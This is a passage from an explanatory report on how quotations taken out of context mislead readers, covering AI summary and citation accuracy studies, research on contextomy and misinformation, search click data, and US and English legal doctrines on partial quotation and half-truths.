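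Human annotators agreed reasonably well on the types, with a kappa of 0.76 on 15 citations and 0.63 on another 49. The eight models tested, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, had the most trouble with errors that depend on meaning, such as over-generalisation. About 65% of the citations in VeriCite are wrong, but this doesn't indicate the error rate in real papers, because people created most of the errors on purpose. Each model is also given only the relevant passage from the source, so it could do well on VeriCite and still miss a condition elsewhere in the paper.

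### Are people more accurate than AI?

Comparing the 17% for medical authors with the figures for AI systems doesn't mean much, because the studies don't count the same things. The 17% is higher than the 11% for Google's AI Overviews but lower than the 30% of statements that lacked support when GPT-4o answered with web search. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes the GPT-4o result, which comes from Wu and colleagues (2025).

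| | Studies of medical authors | Audits of AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A citation or reference in an article | Usually a claim or sentence |
| Claim with no citation | Not counted | Counted as a failure in some audits |
| Accurate citation of a review instead of the original study | Often counted as an error | Passes |
| Who decides | People | Mostly language models |
| What they check | Published articles, mostly peer-reviewed | Answers written in seconds or minutes |

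Excluding secondary quotations (the third row) lowers the total in the 2015 review from 25.4% to 21.5%. How partial support is counted can matter far more. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on open biomedical questions. One judge model classed 15.9% of 4,649 real citations as pointing to the wrong paper, and another classed 10.6% that way. The overall results also class 46.7% of the citations as only partly supported, and a strict human grader might call many of those minor errors. The error rate could then be anything from 11% to 63%. The judges worked from titles and abstracts, so the full text may fully support some of the citations classed as partly supported.

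The tasks also differ in difficulty. A medical researcher may spend months on a paper in a familiar field, and reviewers and editors then read it, while a search assistant answers questions on any subject immediately. But the assistant can use at least part of the source's text as it answers, whereas a researcher may cite a paper from memory.

A fair comparison would give people and AI systems the same topics and access to the same documents. Graders would check a random sample of statements from both against the full sources, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each one. They would use one definition of error and record omitted conditions separately from invented claims and wrong links. Nobody seems to have done all of this, but two studies come reasonably close, with opposite results.

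In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) used a system called WikiCrow to write 240 articles about human genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. Experts graded 375 statements from the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles without knowing which set each statement came from.

| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
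| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

The researchers attributed 12 of WikiCrow's unsupported statements and 26 of Wikipedia's to faulty reasoning, which includes claiming more than a finding supports. Most of the others had misplaced or overly broad citations. Because the grading was blind, the comparison is good evidence that a 2024 system could beat Wikipedia on this task. It isn't evidence that AI beats specialists, because volunteers write Wikipedia and gene articles don't have to be reviewed before they appear. FutureHouse built WikiCrow and employed most of the researchers.

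In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest of new research. They looked for three ways of broadening a result: dropping the quantity or group it applied to, changing it from the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation.

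The odds that a summary contained such a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI models as for the experts. The abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" overstates the difference, because odds are not probabilities. If 30% of the expert summaries had a broad conclusion, for instance, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 68% of the AI summaries had one, a little over twice the share. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles.

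This measure is closer to context stripping than WikiCrow's is, because a summary can turn "reduced relapses in these patients" into "reduces relapses" without inventing anything. It is also rather strict, since Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions, and a change of tense won't mislead every reader. The models are now well out of date, and the comparison with experts didn't include Claude, whose summaries stayed closest to the originals in a separate test on abstracts. In that test, asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more common.

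## How does a quotation out of context affect readers?

Most of the authors in the previous section misstated their sources in their own words, but a writer can also mislead readers by quoting a source exactly and leaving out the sentences that show what the quotation meant. The journalist Milton Mayer coined the word "contextomy" to describe how Julius Streicher, editor of the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, printed shortened passages from the Talmud that seemed to recommend greed and ritual murder.

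In 2005, the communication researcher Matthew McGlone wrote two papers on quoting out of context, *Quoted Out of Context* and *Contextomy*. He defines contextomy as taking words from their original setting in a way that distorts what the source meant. The fault is leaving out the sentences that would have made the meaning clear.

A contextomy names the right speaker, whereas false attribution credits words to someone who never said them. ChatGPT did the latter in the EBU study when it credited a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky. Cherry-picking, a term usually applied to data, means reporting the results that suit a conclusion and ignoring the rest. It can mislead readers even if the writer describes each chosen result accurately.

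### Two sentences about evolution

Biologists often call quoting out of context "quote mining" when opponents of evolution do it to win an argument. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky complained in 1973 that stringing together out-of-context quotations was creationists' favourite sport.

The Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* examines a quotation from John Reader's March 1981 *New Scientist* article on fossil hominids, the extinct relatives and possible ancestors of modern humans. Robert Kofahl quoted the article in *Handy Dandy Evolution Refuter* as evidence that scientists end up discrediting or forgetting these fossils. The quotation begins "Not many (if any) [fossil hominids] have held the stage for long", with the words in square brackets added by Kofahl. Reader adds that the public could be forgiven for thinking each new arrival "no less ephemeral than the weather forecast".

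In the article, the sentence just before this one introduces *Australopithecus afarensis* as the latest candidate for "the oldest evidence of mankind's existence". So each fossil lost only its status as the oldest, when somebody found an older one, and that hardly counts against human evolution.

Kofahl's insertion made the quotation more misleading. Without it, readers might have wondered "not many what?" and suspected that something was missing. The added words fill that gap with the wrong answer. Software that rewrites passages so they make sense on their own has to fill the same kind of gap, and it could make the same mistake even when nobody is trying to refute anyone.

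In a well-known example from *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin confesses that the idea of natural selection forming the eye seems "absurd in the highest possible degree". People who quote this as an admission of defeat stop before Darwin answers the objection. In the next sentence, which begins "Yet reason tells me", he argues that if useful steps lead from a very simple eye to a complex one, the difficulty "can hardly be considered real".

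A retrieval system that always added the next sentence to a passage would repair Darwin's quotation but not Reader's, because the text missing from Reader's comes before the quoted sentence.

Quoting someone out of context can also make readers think that person holds a view they were warning against. The Fallacy Files' *Familiar Misquotations* describes how this happened to the newspaper editor Ben Bradlee, apparently starting with a book by Dixy Lee Ray. Bradlee had warned that a journalist who says "To hell with the news" and takes up causes instead will attract a "kooky constituency" and waste time responding to it. The misquotation presents the imagined journalist's words as Bradlee's own view.

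### Does reading the original undo the damage?

McGlone found that a contextomy (a quotation taken out of context) can keep influencing people even after they read the words in their original context. An AI company that adds links to its answers is relying on readers to open the source and correct the impression left by a misleading passage. McGlone's finding suggests that some of that impression may remain even if they do.

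Psychologists have found similar results with other kinds of misinformation and call this the continued influence effect. In the early experiments, people read a story, then a correction of a detail in it, and then answered questions that required inference. The corrections consistently reduced the false detail's influence but did not eliminate it.

A quotation out of context is an unusual kind of misinformation because every word in it may be accurate, yet readers draw a false conclusion from it. In the fictional drug trial, the 70-year-old patient reads "No serious side effects were seen" and concludes that the drug is safe, although nobody has said so.

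Conclusions that readers draw for themselves seem to be harder to correct. Psychologists at Kent State University gave people a news report about a theft from a house, as Pacific Standard's *The Danger of Impartial Reporting* (2016) recounts. One version accused the homeowner's son, while another only mentioned him and left readers to infer his guilt. The research paper, *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, describes three experiments. In the first, a correction helped in both conditions but was much less effective when the report had only implied the falsehood. In the second, the difference remained even when the correction came with an alternative explanation of events. The third ruled out the simplest reason for the difference, that readers of the implied version didn't believe the correction.

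These experiments used news reports instead of clipped quotations, so they support McGlone's finding only indirectly. There is also contrary evidence, since the lingering effect is hard to find when the misinformation is about a person's character. In one such experiment, people formed an impression of a fictitious John from a list of things he had done, including kicking his dog, and the researchers then retracted the claim about the dog. Four experiments on impressions of people found no lasting effect, and only one of three later experiments did. Readers may recover fairly well from a quotation that makes its speaker look bad, and less well from one that gives them a wrong idea of how something works or what caused it, but nobody has established this difference.

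Teaching people to look out for missing context has helped only slightly. In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, researchers showed people either a video about decontextualisation (in their usage, presenting something without its context) or a control video. People who saw the long version rated misleading examples as more manipulative than the control group did, by 0.11 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen viewer would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 53% of the time. A shorter version had no significant effect. The videos didn't make people more suspicious of honest content.

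### Can software spot a distorted headline?

Newspapers shorten quotations to fit them into headlines, and the article underneath usually contains the fuller version, so headlines are a convenient place to test whether software can detect a change of meaning. Song, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this on Korean news in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*. One of their headlines quotes a financial expert as warning that a debt crisis like Greece's is on the horizon. It omits a condition given in the article, where the expert says only that the country may end up like Greece if it doesn't maintain its fiscal health.

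The researchers collected about 400,000 articles, published up to 2019, that had a direct quotation in both the headline and the text. They drew 2,000 at random and removed those in which the headline quotation also appeared word for word in the article. Two journalism students labelled 814 of the remaining 1,600 headlines as changing the speaker's meaning and 786 as harmless edits. The students had trained for two weeks and agreed closely on a set of 200 articles (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). If the 2,000 were typical, about 41% of headline quotations in this collection misrepresented the speaker.

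The detector, QuoteCSE, turns quotations into vectors, as a retrieval system does with chunks. Song and colleagues trained it on 69,020 unlabelled articles. For each one, the software found the quotation in the text that was most similar to the headline's and treated it as the match. It picked another quotation from the same article as a non-match. Training then adjusted the vectors to make this quantity small:

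loss = −log( e^(s(h, p)/τ) / Σ [e^(s(h, pⱼ)/τ) + e^(s(h, nⱼ)/τ)] )

In this formula, h is the headline quotation, p is its match, and s is cosine similarity. The sum runs over a batch of 16 articles, each contributing a match pⱼ and a non-match nⱼ. The constant τ controls how much weight the loss gives to the other quotations most similar to the headline. The loss is small when the headline is much closer to its own match than to the other 31 quotations. The non-match from the same article is the most useful of these because it is on the same topic, so the model has to learn a finer difference than subject matter. The researchers left out articles whose best match had a similarity below 0.75, since those headlines might already be distorted.

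A small classifier then compares the headline's vector with that of the closest quotation in the article and predicts whether the meaning has changed. It had an F1 score of 0.77. F1 combines the share of flagged headlines that are distorted with the share of distorted headlines that are flagged. BERT, a standard language model of the time, scored 0.754 after training on the same labels.

Neither score is very impressive. Slightly over half of the labelled headlines were distorted, so a program that flagged every headline would score about 0.67. QuoteCSE scored the same when the researchers trained it without the non-matches from the same article. It also wrongly flagged headlines that fairly combined two remarks. One headline read "Prison-like conditions... Poor food", and the speaker had said both things, but in separate quotations. The classifier couldn't detect this because it looks at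 only one quotation at a time.

The larger limitation for RAG is that Song and colleagues removed exact matches from their data, because simple text matching can find them without any training. But a quotation can match the article exactly and still mislead, as Darwin's does, and the typical problem in retrieval is an exact copy with its context missing. QuoteCSE would presumably not flag such a copy, because it compares quotations with each other and ignores the reporter's sentences around them. Current language models could read the headline together with the entire article, which should remove some of these limits. The task may still be hard for them, since models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol had trouble with over-generalised citations in the VeriCite test.

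### Does it matter that a search system has no motive?

A search system that selects passages by their similarity to a question can produce the same misleading quotation as a person who deliberately quotes out of context. When the British Homeopathic Association submitted evidence to a House of Commons inquiry, it reported one paper's conclusion as "There is some evidence that homeopathic treatments are more effective than placebo". It left out the warning that came next, that this evidence was weak because the trials were of low quality and that the better trials were more likely to be negative. A system that splits documents into fixed-size passages could separate the same two sentences by accident.

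A reader who sees only the first sentence of a passage gets the same wrong idea whether a quote miner or a search system left out the rest. A quote miner deliberately omits the inconvenient sentence every time, but a search system omits it only when the text happens to be split before that sentence and the part containing it scores too low to be retrieved. Because the system's omissions aren't chosen to support a position, they should mislead readers in both directions.

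Readers can guard against a misleading quotation when they know the motive behind it. Advertisements for the 1995 film *Se7en* quoted *Entertainment Weekly*'s critic as calling it "a small masterpiece", but the critic was praising the opening credits and had given the film a B−. Most people know that studios want to sell tickets, so they discount the advertisements. An AI answer with a link to a respectable journal gives readers no such reason to doubt the quotation.

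People with good intentions also quote out of context. The Fallacy Files' page on the subject opens with a line from Jesse Jackson, "Text, without context, is pretext". A correspondent pointed out that this quotation is itself incomplete. The original, which the theologian Donald Carson attributes to his father, ends "a pretext for a proof text". A proof text is a Bible verse offered as proof of a doctrine. The site prints the correction in a footnote.

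### Do leading questions bring back agreeable passages?

A reader's motive for asking a question can affect which passage the software retrieves. Suppose the paper on homeopathy is in a document store, with the favourable sentence and the warning in different chunks. Someone asks, "What evidence is there that homeopathy is more effective than placebo?" The question shares most of its words with the favourable sentence, which will probably rank first. A sceptic who asks about the quality of homeopathy trials is more likely to get the warning. Both readers could get a real citation to the same paper but form opposite beliefs about it.

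This shouldn't happen with every leading question. Authors who reject a claim usually repeat it first, so a search for the claim often finds the rebuttal too. For example, "Why does wet hair give you a cold?" closely matches any passage on wet hair and colds, including one that calls the idea a myth. Similarity scores should favour the questioner's side mainly when the two sides use different words, as with "more effective" and "methodological quality".

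That is a prediction based on how the scores work. Researchers could test it by taking documents that contain both a claim and its limits, asking about each claim in a favourable, a hostile and a neutral form, and counting how often the search returns the limits. They would need to score the written answers separately, because a language model's answer may follow the question's premise even when the retrieved text contradicts it.

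How people phrase a search affects whether they see an AI answer. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, Google showed an AI Overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Someone who types "why is homeopathy better than placebo" is therefore much more likely to get one than someone who types "homeopathy trials". Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment with mock search pages, in which AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and their support for policies.

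### How often do people open the source?

The best evidence comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension changed nothing for 396 of them. For another 374, chosen at random, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Over 95% of people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure. Google produced an overview for about 42% of their 70,132 searches, including the overviews that the extension hid.

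| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The overviews therefore cut clicks by 38%. The two groups behaved almost identically when Google produced no overview, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. The trade site PPC Land reported that a June 2026 revision put the fall at 39.8%.

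Even with the overviews hidden, more than half of these searches led to no outside website. Many people were evidently content with a snippet before AI Overviews existed, so AI has strengthened an old habit. Some of those searches, such as one for the time in Tokyo, will have needed no checking.

Readers who click an ordinary search result aren't necessarily checking the overview. In a later article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that citations inside the overviews drew only about 8% of all clicks. If that means clicks on pages with an overview, readers clicked roughly three citations for every hundred overviews. The other clicks may lead to different sources, because Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews didn't appear in the first page of results. A reader who opens the top result instead of the citation may therefore not find the caveat that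 the overview left out.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) gives an even lower figure. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to search pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. Summaries weren't randomly assigned to searches, so the gap between 8% and 15% could partly reflect different kinds of search. The 1% is probably a little low, since Pew counted only the first three links in each summary and only the next page each person visited.

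Neither study recorded whether people clicked more when an answer was important to them. Someone deciding whether to take a drug may be more careful than someone settling a bet, and an average over all searches would hide that difference. But readers need some reason to be careful, and a passage quoted without its exception often looks complete. In Agarwal and Sen's survey after the experiment, people rated the results equally good, and information equally easy to find, with and without the overviews. These ratings can't show whether the overviews misled people, because people who never saw a caveat don't know they missed it.

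## How does the law judge a part against the whole text?

Few readers open the source behind an AI answer, so it matters who is responsible when the answer omits something they would have learned from the source. Courts have settled similar disputes about newspapers, broadcasters, companies and lawyers, and have begun to settle them about Google's AI Overviews. Judges also follow a rule of interpreting a sentence in a statute, treaty or contract by reading it with the rest of the document.

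### Reading a statute as a whole

American lawyers call this rule the whole-text canon. The US Supreme Court applied it in *King v. Burwell* (2015), which depended on the meaning of a phrase in the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. The Act offered tax credits to people who bought insurance through "an Exchange established by the State". An exchange is a marketplace for health plans, and thirty-four states hadn't set one up, so the federal government ran the exchanges there. On its own, the phrase seems to deny the credits to everyone in those states.

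The Court decided by six votes to three that people in those states could have the credits. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on other parts of the Act. One section required the federal government to set up "such Exchange" if a state didn't, which suggests that the federal exchange takes the place of the state's. Another section limited an exchange's customers to people living in the state that established it. If the federal exchanges didn't count as established by a state, they couldn't have had any customers.

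Justice Antonin Scalia read the same Act and reached the opposite conclusion. Under another section, a US territory with its own exchange would count as a state, and Scalia pointed out that Congress had written nothing similar for the federal government. He wrote that context was "not an excuse for rewriting" the law. Judges who read the whole text can still disagree, but both sides here had all the relevant sections in front of them.

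Courts read a statute as a whole mainly because legislators vote on the whole bill. Drafters put definitions and exceptions in separate sections to avoid repeating them, so a judge who applied one section without its definition would be enforcing a rule that nobody had passed. Reading the whole text also helps people who have to obey the law, because they can read the rest of a statute but can't find out what each drafter had in mind.

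Judges often go further and assume that a word has the same meaning throughout a statute and that no phrase merely repeats another. For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (2013), the law professors Abbe Gluck and Lisa Schultz Bressman checked such assumptions by surveying 137 congressional counsel, the staff who draft federal statutes. They report that different committees often write different parts of a long bill, with little chance to make the wording match. Counsel also repeat things on purpose, to make sure that a provision covers a particular case or to reassure someone who cares about it. A difference in wording that looks meaningful to a judge may exist only because different committees wrote the two passages.

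This objection is strong against drawing conclusions from small differences in wording, but much weaker against reading the rest of the statute. An exception in section 40 limits the rule in section 3 even if the people who wrote them never met. Roberts conceded that the Affordable Care Act contained "more than a few examples of inartful drafting" but still used its other sections to help interpret it.

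### Treaties and contracts

For treaties, the equivalent rule is in Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). Interpreters must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the whole text with its preamble and annexes. It also includes any agreement about the treaty that all the parties made in connection with concluding it, and any related document that some parties made then and the others accepted.

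Interpreters must also consider the parties' later agreements and practice in applying the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law. The whole therefore includes more than the treaty's own text, and a retrieval system that gave the model every page could still leave out an agreement that changes what one of those pages means. Article 32 gives drafting history a lesser role, mainly to confirm a reading or to help when the text remains obscure or leads to an absurd result.

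Contract law has a similar rule. Section 1641 of California's Civil Code requires courts to read a contract as a whole and give effect to every part, if that is reasonably practicable. The credit card agreement described earlier sets a minimum payment of $15, with an exception for customers who owe less. If California law governed the agreement, a bank couldn't demand $15 from a customer who owed $10 by quoting only the sentence that sets the minimum, because the customer agreed to the exception too.

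An objection like Gluck and Bressman's applies to contracts, since companies often assemble them from old templates and the clauses don't always fit together. When two clauses conflict, American courts generally give more weight to the specific one than to the general one. This usually favours the exception, which a search may well rank below the rule.

### The rule of completeness

A judge interpreting a contract has the whole text, but a trial jury hears only what the parties introduce, and each party picks the parts that help its side. The federal version of the rule of completeness is Rule 106 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence. When one party introduces part of a statement, the current wording in the U.S. Code's *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Statements* lets the other party add further parts, or a separate statement, that "in fairness ought to be considered at the same time".

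The committee that proposed the latest amendment gives an example in its explanatory note, which Capra, Saltzburg and Arguello (2023) reprint in *Evidence*, a supplement to a law school textbook. A murder defendant admits that he owned the murder weapon and adds, in the same statement, that he sold it months before the killing. The prosecutor introduces only the admission. The jury will probably think he admitted to owning the weapon at the time of the crime, which he didn't.

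The rule then works as follows:

1. The adverse party, here the defence, asks for the rest. The party that quoted the statement can't use Rule 106 to add to its own quotation.
2. The judge decides whether the quoted part creates a false impression of the statement, and whether the missing part would correct it.
3. If so, the defence can have the sentence about the sale introduced straight away, without waiting for its turn to present evidence. Judges may also allow it later.

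Until December 2023, a prosecutor in some courts could quote a defendant's admission and then use a hearsay objection to keep out the rest of the same statement. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts, and courts generally exclude it. A long-standing exemption covers a party's own words, but only when the opponent offers them, so it helped the prosecutor and not the defence. The 2023 amendment made the missing part admissible over a hearsay objection. In the committee's view, a party that presents a distortion has forfeited its right to object to the correction.

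How the jury may use the added words depends on the case. If the dispute is about why a person acted as they did, the added words matter only because they show what that person had heard, whether or not it was true. But the sentence about selling the gun corrects the false impression only if the defendant really did sell the gun, so the jury may treat it as evidence of the sale.

The 2023 amendment also extended Rule 106, which had covered only writings and recordings, to statements in any form, including unrecorded speech and sign language. Most courts already admitted the rest of an oral statement on other grounds. Someone who wants to add the missing part of an unrecorded statement must still provide evidence that the speaker made that part of the statement, and the judge can exclude it if the difficulty of proving it substantially outweighs its value.

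State courts have their own rules. A comment in Pennsylvania Courts' *Rule 106. Remainder of or Related Writings or Recorded Statements* (2025) notes that the state's rule still applies only to written or recorded statements and does not address hearsay. The defendant in the example could therefore have a harder time in a Pennsylvania court than in a federal one.

Rule 106 admits only what is needed to correct a false impression left by the part already quoted, not the whole document. A passage doesn't qualify merely because it is relevant and helps the other side. Capra and colleagues use the committee's note to show that a defendant who first denied a crime and later confessed can't insist on adding the denial just because it contradicts the confession.

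Suppose a drug company quoted "No serious side effects were seen" from the fictional trial report in court to show that its drug was safe. The other side could probably use Rule 106 to add the heading "First month" and the later cases of liver failure. It couldn't use the rule to add a section on how the investigators recruited patients, unless that section also corrected the impression the quotation gave, for example by giving the age limit. If the company had quoted only the relapse figures, to show what happened in the first month, the liver failures might not be admitted under this rule at all, because what fairness requires depends on what the quotation is used to show.

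The rule also depends on an opponent who has read the document and wants to find the missing sentence, and there is no such opponent when a person asks a chatbot a question.

### An accurate clip of a sermon

On 23 March 2007, the ABC programme *20/20* broadcast a report on wealthy preachers. The correspondent, John Stossel, introduced the television minister Frederick Price with the words "her pastor, Fred Price, boasts that", before a clip in which Price claimed to own seven luxury cars, a helicopter, a jet and a $6 million yacht, and to live in a 25-room mansion. Price did say this, but in the sermon he was speaking as an imaginary man who was rich and spiritually unfulfilled. ABC broadcast a correction and an apology in May, and Price sued for defamation.

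A federal trial court in California dismissed the case. It compared the clip with Price's actual possessions and found the clip "substantially true", which is a defence to defamation. Price lived in a house worth $4.6 million and flew in a jet owned by his church.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, disagreed. In *Price v. Stossel*, Judge Mary Schroeder (2010) held that the trial court had made the wrong comparison, because when a publisher presents something as a quotation, a court must compare its meaning with what the speaker's words meant in their original context. The clip made Price appear to be talking about himself, when in the sermon he was telling a story about somebody else. This materially changed the meaning, so Price had a reasonable chance of proving the clip false.

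ABC and the other defendants asked the court to reconsider. They argued, according to the press-freedom group RCFP, that the judges should also have considered Price's many public statements about his wealth. The court refused to rehear the case. The objection has some force as an argument about damages, since a clip can't do much harm to a man's reputation if he regularly makes the same boast himself, but Schroeder expressly left damages open, along with ABC's intent. The ruling allowed the claim about the clip to continue without deciding whether ABC was liable. Price's other claims, that the programme implied he was a criminal or dishonest, failed.

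An evaluator testing an AI system can easily make the trial court's mistake. An evaluator who checks whether an answer is true may accept a quotation because its facts are right. But quoting a source also implies something about what the source meant, and the evaluator can check that only against the source.

### When altered words change the meaning

The Ninth Circuit took its test from *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a 1991 US Supreme Court case. Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst who had worked at the Sigmund Freud Archives, sued over a magazine profile that attributed quotations to him that he denied saying. The Court could compare the published quotations with more than 40 hours of taped interviews.

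In one passage, the magazine quoted Masson as saying that his superiors considered him an "intellectual gigolo". According to Schroeder, he had actually said on the tape that they considered him "a private asset but a public liability" and too junior for important analysts to be "caught dead with". In the Supreme Court's view, jurors could reasonably decide that the printed version meant something materially different from the taped one.

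Under the Court's ruling, even a deliberate change to a speaker's words doesn't make a quotation false unless it materially changes the meaning, so a reporter can correct the speaker's grammar without risking a defamation verdict. The Court also observed that an exact quotation can distort the speaker's meaning if it is taken out of context. The Ninth Circuit applied this point to Price's sermon 19 years later.

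The EBU's example of "savage pay cuts" becoming "drastic pay reductions" would probably pass this test, despite the careless misquotation. Darwin's sentence about the eye would probably fail it if quoted word for word without the answer that follows. Software that only checks whether a quotation matches its source would wrongly reject the first and accept the second.

In the United States, a public figure who sues over a quotation must prove that it was false and that the writer acted with "actual malice", meaning that the writer knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Masson had to meet this standard, and in 1994 a jury found for the writer, Janet Malcolm.

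### A headline and the article below it

Price's viewers could not see the rest of the sermon during the programme, but newspaper readers can usually see the rest of the story. The leading English case on whether they are expected to read it is *Charleston v. News Group Newspapers* (1995). Under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?", the *News of the World* had printed photographs that appeared to show Ann Charleston and Ian Smith, two actors from the Australian soap opera *Neighbours*, having sex. The article explained that the makers of a computer game had put the actors' faces on other people's bodies without their consent, and it described the actors as victims.

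The actors' lawyers accepted that nobody who read the article would think badly of the actors. But they argued that the newspaper had defamed their clients to the many people who look only at the headlines and pictures. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, rejected the claim. In English libel law, a publication has a single meaning, the one an ordinary, reasonable reader would take from all of it, so a claimant can't base a case on people who read only part of it.

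This rule is convenient for courts, which would otherwise have to work out how much of an article different readers had read. It is also a fiction, as the judges knew, and the browsing data in the previous section show how little of the available text many people read. Lord Nicholls qualified the rule by warning that newspapers that print defamatory headlines are "playing with fire", because an ordinary reader might not notice a correction far down the article, let alone one on another page.

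An AI answer with a link is closer to Lord Nicholls's example than to the actors' case, because the correction is on a different website, perhaps thirty pages into a PDF, rather than below the headline. A German court has now addressed this point directly, as described below.

### Half-truths and silence

US securities law treats a public company's incomplete statement differently from its silence. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), investors had sued Macquarie, whose subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a type with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell by 41%.

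Item 303, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation, requires companies to disclose known trends likely to affect their income. Moab, an investor, argued that violating Item 303 was enough for a fraud claim under another SEC regulation, Rule 10b-5(b). That rule forbids making false statements or omitting facts necessary to make "the statements made" not misleading.

The justices unanimously disagreed with Moab. The rule covers half-truths, which are true statements that leave out critical qualifying information, but not pure omissions, in which somebody says nothing on the subject. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Not mentioning it to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them that he had dessert is a half-truth.

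Investors can still sue if an omission made a particular statement misleading, and the SEC can enforce its own disclosure rules. For example, if Macquarie had told investors that demand for its storage looked secure, leaving out the sulphur limit might have made that statement a half-truth.

The distinction between silence and a half-truth helps sort the failures of retrieval systems. A search assistant that finds nothing about side effects and gives no answer leaves the user uninformed, while one that answers "No serious side effects were seen" gives the user a half-truth. Audits that count both as "missing information" group a fairly harmless failure with a much more dangerous one.

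The Court also compared Rule 10b-5(b) with section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which expressly creates liability for leaving out facts that a company has to state in a registration statement. Rule 10b-5(b) has no such wording, and the Court called this absence telling. Gluck and Bressman's objection has some force here, because Congress wrote section 11(a) and the SEC wrote the rule nine years later. But the phrase "statements made" supports the decision well enough without the comparison.

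### A lawyer's missing sentence

Lawyers who crop a quotation in a court filing risk a penalty even if nobody loses anything as a result. In *Precision Specialty Metals v. United States* (2003), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld a formal reprimand of a Justice Department lawyer for doing this.

The US Court of International Trade ordered the government to file a document "forthwith". The government's lawyer filed it days later, and the judge ruled that this was too late. The lawyer asked the judge to reconsider and quoted an appeals court's definition of "forthwith", which included "as soon as the object may be accomplished by reasonable exertion". The lawyer left out the next sentence of that opinion, which repeated a Supreme Court remark that, in court procedure, the word usually means within 24 hours.

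The quotation stopped where a badly placed chunk boundary might have split the text. The quoted sentence is accurate and complete, and only the next sentence shows that the definition works against the lawyer's argument. The filing also quoted a second opinion selectively.

The Court of International Trade imposed the reprimand under its version of Rule 11, which makes lawyers responsible for what they sign. US courts generally judge lawyers under this rule by what a reasonable lawyer would have done, so good intentions alone are no excuse. The judge's ability to look up the full opinion was no excuse either. Judges have to rely on lawyers' quotations because they can't check every one. Readers of AI answers are in much the same position, but with far less training.

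### How the tests compare

| Situation | What counts as the whole | Whose understanding governs | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in a US federal trial (Rule 106) | As much of the statement, or of related ones, as fairness requires | The jury's likely impression, as the judge assesses it | No |
| Quotation of a public figure in the US (*Masson*, *Price*) | What the speaker said, in its original setting | The audience's, compared with what the speaker meant | Yes, the publisher must have known of the falsity or been reckless |
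| Headline in England (*Charleston*) | The headline, pictures and article together | An ordinary, reasonable reader who reads all of it | Not for deciding the meaning |
| Company statement to US investors (*Macquarie*) | The statement and the facts needed to keep it from misleading | A reasonable investor's | Yes, the claim is for fraud |
| Lawyer's quotation in a US court filing (*Precision*) | The surrounding text of the cited opinion | The judge who relies on it | Not necessarily |

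No test requires anybody to reproduce the whole document. Each one treats an omission as important if it changes what the audience would believe.

Courts disagree most about text that the audience could have read but may not have. In *Charleston*, the article below the headline protected the newspaper, but in *Precision*, the full opinion didn't protect the lawyer, even though it was in any law library. The difference makes sense if the question is how much effort it takes to find the missing words. A newspaper reader only has to look down the page, while a judge has to find another document and then the right sentence in it.

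Intent matters mostly when somebody wants to punish the speaker or collect damages. Rule 106 only adds the missing sentence to the evidence, so the judge does not need to find out why it was left out. A rule that doesn't depend on intent suits software, which has no intentions, although the company that runs it may know about a fault and fail to fix it.

Defamation law protects reputations and Rule 10b-5 protects investors, so these rules would do little for the 70-year-old who concludes from two sentences of a trial report that a drug is safe. A patient harmed by an incomplete answer would need another claim, such as negligence.

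### Google in a Munich court

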